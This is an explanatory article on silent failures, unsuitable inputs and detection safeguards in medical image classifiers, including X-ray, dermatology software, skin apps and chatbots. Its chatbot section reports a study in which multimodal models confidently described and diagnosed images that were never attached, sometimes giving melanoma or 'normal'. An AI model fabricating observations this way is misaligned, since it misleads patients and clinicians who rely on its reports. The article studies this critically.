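A silent failure is a wrong answer given with high confidence, and unfamiliar images are only one possible cause. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested whether confidence scores can detect a classifier's errors, whatever their cause. They used classifiers of chest X-rays, skin lesions, cells under a fluorescence microscope and lung nodules in CT scans. The test images included ordinary images, artificially blurred or brightened images, images from other hospitals or laboratory batches, and images of disease variants absent from training.

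The experiments measured the error rate while removing cases one at a time, starting with the least confident, and averaged the results. Suppose a classifier gets one of four cases wrong. If it is least confident about that case, the error rates are 25%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and the average is about 6%. If it is most confident about that case, they are 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, and the average is about 52%. The accuracy is the same in both examples, but the second error is a silent failure because the classifier's confidence gives no warning of it.

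None of the published methods that Bungert and colleagues tested did better than MSP across the whole range of conditions. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities, gave the best results overall but improved only slightly on MSP. On chest X-rays from another hospital, for example, it lowered the average error from 23.1% to 22.1%.

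The largest failure was on skin lesions, which the classifier had to label as benign or malignant. The average error with MSP was 0.5% on ordinary test images, but 49.3% on two types of keratosis (a rough, scaly growth) that were absent from training. No method brought the error on these growths below 45%. One type was benign and the other malignant, so one of the classifier's two labels was correct for every image. The classifier still made mistakes on these growths, and its confidence was almost no help in detecting them.

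The good result for MSP doesn't necessarily contradict OpenMIBOOD, because the two studies measure different things. OpenMIBOOD credits a detector for rejecting a slide from another scanner even if the classifier labels the slide correctly, whereas Bungert and colleagues would count that rejection against the detector. They also didn't test distance-based detectors such as Mahalanobis or ViM, so their results don't show whether using features would catch more errors. Their error measure is closer to what matters to a patient, but it can't score a classifier's response to an image that belongs to none of its classes, because such an image has no correct label.

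The results also varied between hospitals. One method, a network with an extra output trained to predict the network's confidence, performed best on skin lesions from a cancer centre in New York but did worse than the others on lesions from a hospital in Barcelona. Monte Carlo dropout worsened results on chest X-rays that were darker than usual and improved them on brighter ones.

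## Observed use and the risks of deployment

Researchers chose the unsuitable images in the experiments described so far, but in real use such images arrive by mistake, as when a patient uploads the wrong photo or a hospital mislabels a scan. The consequences depend on whether the image reaches a classifier of everyday photographs, a medical classifier or a general chatbot. Clinics and archives have documented the mistakes, but researchers have inferred most of the harm to patients from laboratory tests of these systems.

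### Classifiers of everyday photographs

Software that sorts a photo library could run an ImageNet classifier on a picture of a skin mole. The owner would probably notice that the label was absurd, and the harm is small as long as nothing else depends on the label. The harm could be larger if another program acts on the label without showing it to anyone, for instance by hiding or deleting the picture.

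For *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) invited US adults to submit pictures of their skin conditions and received 5,749 in about eight months. Software scored the images for pornographic content and for the presence of children. The team combined the pornography score with a "medical image" score to keep medically relevant pictures, presumably because bare skin alone can trigger such a filter. They excluded 331 submissions for image safety, and some of these may have been harmless pictures of a rash. A wrong deletion removes one contribution from a research collection, but in a consultation service it could keep a patient's picture from reaching the doctor.

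### Knee X-rays filed as chest X-rays

Hospitals select images for a chest X-ray classifier by their DICOM tags, labels in the image file that record details such as the body part. Staff enter some of this information by hand. Wollek, Willem and colleagues point out in *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting* that staff can mix up the labels when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed, so that an image of a knee goes to software that looks for lung disease.

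The raw images for *VinDr-CXR* (2020), a public collection of chest X-rays, included a significant number of outliers. Some showed other body parts because of mismatched tags, and others were side views, X-rays of children or low-quality images. The researchers removed them with a small network that separated suitable from unsuitable images. The team found these outliers while building a dataset, so no patient's care depended on how a classifier handled them.

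To see what could happen in a clinic, Wollek and colleagues rebuilt CheXnet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier, by retraining an ImageNet-pretrained network to recognise 14 chest findings and "no finding". Each output has its own probability, so the network could in principle give all 15 a low value, which a softmax classifier can't do. They tested it on X-rays of other body parts.

They report that the classifier without a detector labelled all of these images as showing lung disease and had an AUROC of 50%. That AUROC is not very informative, because any system that accepts every image gets 50%. The results with detectors are more informative. The table gives AUROC in percent.

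| Detector | Various body parts | Arms and hands | Children's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 67.5 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Energy | 67.2 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Voting, trained with everyday photographs | 93.8 | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Voting, trained with photographs and other X-rays | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The Mahalanobis detector did very well here on knee images, but in Berger and colleagues' experiments it performed close to chance on some unfamiliar chest diseases. Knees may be easier to detect because they look unlike any chest, whereas a fractured rib appears in an otherwise familiar image.

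Wollek and colleagues developed the voting method, which accepts an image if at least one of the 15 outputs exceeds its own threshold. The network also trains on unsuitable images and learns to give them a low value on every output, whereas a healthy chest should get a high value for "no finding". Training with only 3,088 ImageNet photographs was enough to reach an AUROC of about 90% or more on X-rays of other body parts, even though everyday photographs hardly ever turn up in a radiology department. But with about 218,000 photographs, nearly three times the number of chest X-rays, the average AUROC for the chest findings fell from 83.0% to 80.2%.

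If a chest X-ray classifier confidently labels a knee X-ray as a collapsed lung, a radiologist who opens the image will see the mistake at once. But if the hospital uses the classifier to decide which images to read first, the knee image would move up the queue and a patient with a real collapsed lung would wait longer. Wollek and colleagues also expect doctors to stop trusting software that repeatedly makes such errors. Both harms are plausible, but the researchers used public image collections and didn't observe either.

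### What reaches a skin classifier

Archives of skin images also contain images of other things. *Deep Learning for Diagnostic Binary Classification of Multiple-Lesion Skin Diseases* describes a Danish hospital's collection of 19,641 images that included yellow patient identification slips and pictures of substances that cause contact eczema. Staff had stored these on purpose because the collection served as a clinical reference. A small network trained on 200 skin and 200 non-skin images sorted test images with 99% accuracy. Filtering the collection with this network removed about 16% of the images, presumably including a few skin images by mistake, and left 16,453.

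The public sends in fewer unrelated images but more with quality problems. In Ward and colleagues' collection, 118 of the 5,749 submissions (2.1%) were spam or showed no skin condition. Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023), in *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography*, had dermatologists label 36,509 photographs from a phone app for tracking skin disease. Of these, 726 (2.0%) showed no skin, 6,324 (17%) showed healthy skin, and 7,122 (20%) were too poor to assess.

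Poor quality is less common when patients choose pictures to show a doctor. *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis* rated only 6 of 71 such photographs as bad. The share of unsuitable images thus depends on who takes the picture, why they take it, and what counts as unsuitable. In Jalaboi and colleagues' study, dermatologists largely agreed on which pictures showed no skin but agreed much less on which were of poor quality.

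### Skin classifiers in British clinics

The best evidence from real use concerns DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics that classifies dermoscopic images of suspicious lesions. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers DERM's use at two hospital trusts between July 2021 and October 2022. Several of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics.

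DERM isn't intended for children, rashes, open ulcers, lesions wider than 15 millimetres, lesions under a nail or covered by hair or a tattoo, or anything a doctor has already biopsied. A photographer or healthcare assistant checks for these exclusions before DERM assesses the image, and patients with an excluded lesion stay on the urgent path to a dermatologist. The service saw 14,500 cases, and DERM assessed 10,925 of them. The remaining quarter were probably mostly exclusions and technical failures.

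Some unsuitable images still reached DERM. A routine audit found that staff had taken a small number of images with an unapproved type of dermatoscope. DERM also labelled as benign two deposits of melanoma beneath the skin that had caused no visible change on the surface. A panel later judged that these deposits had not been suitable for the service. An image detector would probably not have helped, since the pictures may have looked like ordinary skin. No patient was discharged on a benign label alone, because a dermatologist reviewed every discharge that DERM proposed.

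The same study shows how a classifier can respond safely to a disease outside its list. DERM has no label for rare skin cancers such as dermal sarcoma. Of 19 rare cancers, it labelled 16 as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, a wrong diagnosis that still led to the right action. The other three, including the two melanoma deposits, got a benign label. DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis that passes its threshold, even if a harmless one is more likely, so a strange lesion with some signs of cancer tends to go to a specialist. This rule also leads to many unnecessary referrals. The first version of DERM recommended discharge for only 41% to 49% of the lesions that needed no referral, and the second for 70% to 73%.

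More recently, in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed 1,230 lesions at their hospital trust in north-west England during the first three months of DERM's use there, starting in November 2024. For 208 lesions (17%), the image was unsuitable for analysis, and a dermatologist reviewed the case instead. This rate is high, given that patients with excluded lesions were not supposed to enter the AI pathway.

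Dermatologists also reviewed 311 cases for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis, and four lesions it had classified as benign were cancers. Without the review, the hospital would have discharged these patients. Nothing in the study suggests that the four images were unsuitable, so they are evidence that DERM can misclassify ordinary inputs, and even a perfect OOD detector might have accepted all four.

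### Skin apps at home

People who use a skin app at home have no photographer to apply a list of exclusions, and they may be the only ones to see the app's answer. A reassuring answer could delay a visit to a doctor, and a false alarm could cause worry and an unnecessary appointment.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested three skin apps and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on 102 clinical photographs, half of which showed cancers. On average, the four recognised 47% of the cancers as malignant, ranging from 33% for the app Rash Detector to 59% for ChatGPT. With 51 cancers, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. All four gave a harmless explanation for a photograph of Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that often appears on the skin. Three called it discolouration after inflammation, and the fourth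 called it a bruise.

The test used suitable photographs of skin lesions, so it measured diagnosis rather than the ability to reject other images. Its only evidence on rejection comes from a fifth app, AI Dermatologist, which Shah and Agarwal excluded because it returned error messages for most of the pictures. An error message may be the safest response to a picture that an app can't handle, but an app that refuses most clinical photographs is of little use. Reporting refusals separately from diagnoses would show how often an app refuses and how accurate it is on the remaining pictures.

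Older studies had the same difficulty. The review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites an analysis of nine studies of six apps, which found high rates of images that the apps could not evaluate. If a study excludes these images, its accuracy figures apply only to the images the apps could evaluate. *From ABCD to AI*, another review, reports that apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% often struggle to reach 80% when ordinary people take the photographs.

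### Confidence in a new clinic

Some systems send a case to a doctor when the classifier's confidence is low. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning predictions made with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, tested this with networks they had pretrained on ImageNet and retrained to tell melanomas from moles. They adjusted the confidence scores on one set of images, then used the networks on seven others. On pictures from a remote dermatology service for US veterans, which were not selected for quality, a typical network had an expected accuracy of 90.7% but an observed accuracy of 77.2%. A clinic that relied on the expected accuracy would anticipate about 9 errors in 100 cases and get about 23.

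Recalibrating the network on the new clinic's pictures might correct this, but it would not solve the problem of images that fit neither label. Two types of keratosis were missing from the training data, and the network called them melanoma as confidently as it did real melanomas. Young and colleagues also tried a training method that lets a network abstain, but the resulting network did not reject keratoses more often than melanomas.

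### Chatbots asked about a skin photograph

A general chatbot has no fixed list of labels, so it can reply that a picture shows a knee or that it can't make out the lesion. In principle, this makes unrelated photographs less of a problem. But the chatbot can also give a diagnosis when the picture is poor or missing.

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on photographs from 5,811 hospital consultations, most of them probably taken by staff with ordinary cameras or phones. Each model listed possible diagnoses and succeeded if the correct one was among its first three. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded in 25% of cases from the images alone, and the other four, smaller models that anyone can download, succeeded in 1.5% to 13%. GPT-4.1 is no longer current, and newer models may do better.

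Photo quality does not seem to be the main reason for the low scores. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 49% of cases on Ward and colleagues' collection of pictures that people took themselves, more than on either of the other two public sets in the comparison. Hospital consultations include more serious and unusual conditions, and 44% of the hospital cases were severe, compared with under 20% in the public collections.

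Adding the referring doctor's notes raised GPT-4.1's success rate to 39%, but the notes also made some answers worse. With notes that suggested a diagnosis, the model failed on 23% of the cases it had solved from the images alone, and with notes that suggested none, it failed on 33%. For LLaVA-Med, a small medical model, the figures were 71% and 57%. A chatbot user at home will often type a guess along with the photo, and a wrong guess might mislead the model in the same way. A doctor may mistake the model's answer for an independent second opinion even though it partly repeats the first doctor's view.

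A missing image is a more extreme kind of unsuitable input. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with questions about images that were not attached. On average, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of a kind common in benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

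The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a skin picture that was not there. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single responses, but diseases were more common in total, and melanoma was one of the frequent ones. Asadi and colleagues warn that a failed upload could therefore produce a diagnosis of melanoma. A response of "normal" might be more dangerous, because it could reassure a person who has melanoma. The tests used bare prompts, and a finished app might detect the missing file before the model answers, so the results show that the failure is possible but not how often users encounter it.

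An OOD detector can't score a missing image, so the simplest protection is for the app to check that the file has arrived and can be opened. The prompt's wording may also matter. When researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, it was less accurate than when the prompt implied that an image was present, so it seems to have handled the two situations differently.

In the same experiments, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six medical-image benchmarks when the researchers removed the images. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret a photograph, and even weaker evidence that it can recognise an unsuitable one.

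### Why most rejected images may be suitable

A detector's usefulness also depends on how often unsuitable images arrive. Suppose a skin service receives 10,000 uploads, of which 200 are unsuitable. This 2% share is close to that of unrelated images in the two public collections above. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of suitable images, so it rejects 490 of the 9,800. If its FPR95 is 30%, it accepts 60 of the unsuitable images and rejects 140. Only 140 of the 630 rejected images, or 22%, are therefore unsuitable.

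With π for the share of uploads that are unsuitable and r for the FPR95, the share of rejections that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to other cases.

| Unsuitable uploads in 10,000 | FPR95 | Unsuitable, accepted | Unsuitable, rejected | Suitable, rejected | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91% | 182 | 18 | 490 | 4% |
| 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 | 490 | 22% |
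| 200 | 0% | 0 | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| 1,700 | 30% | 510 | 1,190 | 415 | 74% |

The first row uses the error rate of MSP on everyday photographs with one of the lesion classifiers described earlier. Such a detector would be almost useless here, since only 18 of the 508 images it rejects are unsuitable. In the third row, even a detector that rejects every unsuitable image is wrong in 71% of its rejections, because the threshold alone determines how many suitable images it rejects. A threshold that accepts 99% of suitable images would reject only 98 of them, but an ordinary detector would also accept more unsuitable ones.

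In the last row, 17% of uploads are unsuitable, as in Earnshaw and colleagues' clinic. Most rejections are then correct, so the same detector can look much better to the staff who handle them, even though the number of unsuitable images that pass rises from 60 to 510. The example assumes that the detector is equally good at catching unsuitable images in both cases, which is unlikely if they are mostly unrelated photographs in one and blurred lesions in the other.

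### Comparing the safeguards

A separate check of image type seems to be the best first step for handling unsuitable images that developers can foresee. Jalaboi and colleagues trained ImageQX, a network small enough to run on a phone, to sort photographs into four groups: lesion, healthy skin, no skin and poor quality. It caught 76% of the pictures without skin and wrongly put about 1% of the others in that group. If the 200 unsuitable uploads in the example all showed no skin, ImageQX would catch 152 and wrongly flag about 98 other uploads. The detector with an FPR95 of 30% catches 140 and wrongly flags 490.

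As with outlier exposure, the advantage may disappear with an unexpected kind of image. A type check also can't help when a clear photograph of skin shows a disease the classifier never learned. For X-rays, the check has to examine the image itself, because the label for the body part may be wrong.

An OOD detector could catch images that nobody foresaw, and it takes little compute to run. But some detectors accept blank images, and some score images far from the training data as more normal than ordinary ones, so a hospital would need to test the detector with the exact network it uses. Unfamiliar skin diseases remain difficult for every detector researchers have tested on them.

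Asking for a new photograph helps with blur, bad light and distance. ImageQX detected 71% of the poor-quality pictures and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. If 20% of 10,000 uploads were poor, it would request 1,420 useful retakes and 560 unnecessary ones. But a retake doesn't make a rash suitable for a mole classifier, and it can change the diagnosis even though the lesion is the same. Young and colleagues examined 79 lesions that clinics had photographed more than once in the same session, and the network's answer for 24 of them varied between photographs. A service that keeps only the answer from the last photograph may therefore replace a correct warning with a false reassurance.

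A clinician who reviews every case, not just those the software rejects, can catch unsuitable images, unfamiliar diseases and ordinary mistakes even when the software doesn't flag a problem. But this review takes up the time that the software was supposed to save. With the first version of DERM at the larger of Thomas and colleagues' two hospital trusts, the reviewing dermatologists overturned 502 of 1,393 proposed discharges, and 11 of these cases were skin cancers, or one cancer for about 46 extra referrals. With the second version, they overturned 588 of 1,486 and found no cancers among them.

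Hospitals may be tempted to drop the review after results like these. Skin Analytics, in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, describes DERM as authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says DERM is conditionally recommended for three years while researchers gather more evidence. Earnshaw and colleagues think it is too early to remove the review, because of the four cancers that DERM called benign. Their argument would hold even if every unsuitable image were caught, but unsuitable images strengthen it, because without a review only the photographer or the software could catch them.

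A service can combine these measures, using each for the errors it catches well. It could first confirm that a file has arrived, then check the image type and quality on the patient's phone while a retake is still easy. The detector could then run, and the service could send rejected images to a clinician instead of back to the patient. In the example, this would add up to 630 reviews per 10,000 uploads, and fewer if the earlier checks had removed some unsuitable images.

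### What regulators require

US and EU rules deal with unsuitable images mostly by making companies define the intended use of their products. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation for software that flags urgent radiology scans requires labelling that describes the input images the software needs and the situations in which it may fail. The EU's AI Act will require instructions for high-risk systems to specify the input data where appropriate. Hospitals and other users that control the input will have to make sure it is relevant to the system's purpose. None of these provisions explicitly requires OOD detection.

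An amending law has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The European Commission had proposed the later date for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

Regulators also require companies to monitor medical devices after they go on sale. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2023 that neither the US nor the British regulator specified which data to collect or how often. A company could therefore monitor the accuracy of its software's diagnoses without counting the unsuitable images the software accepted.
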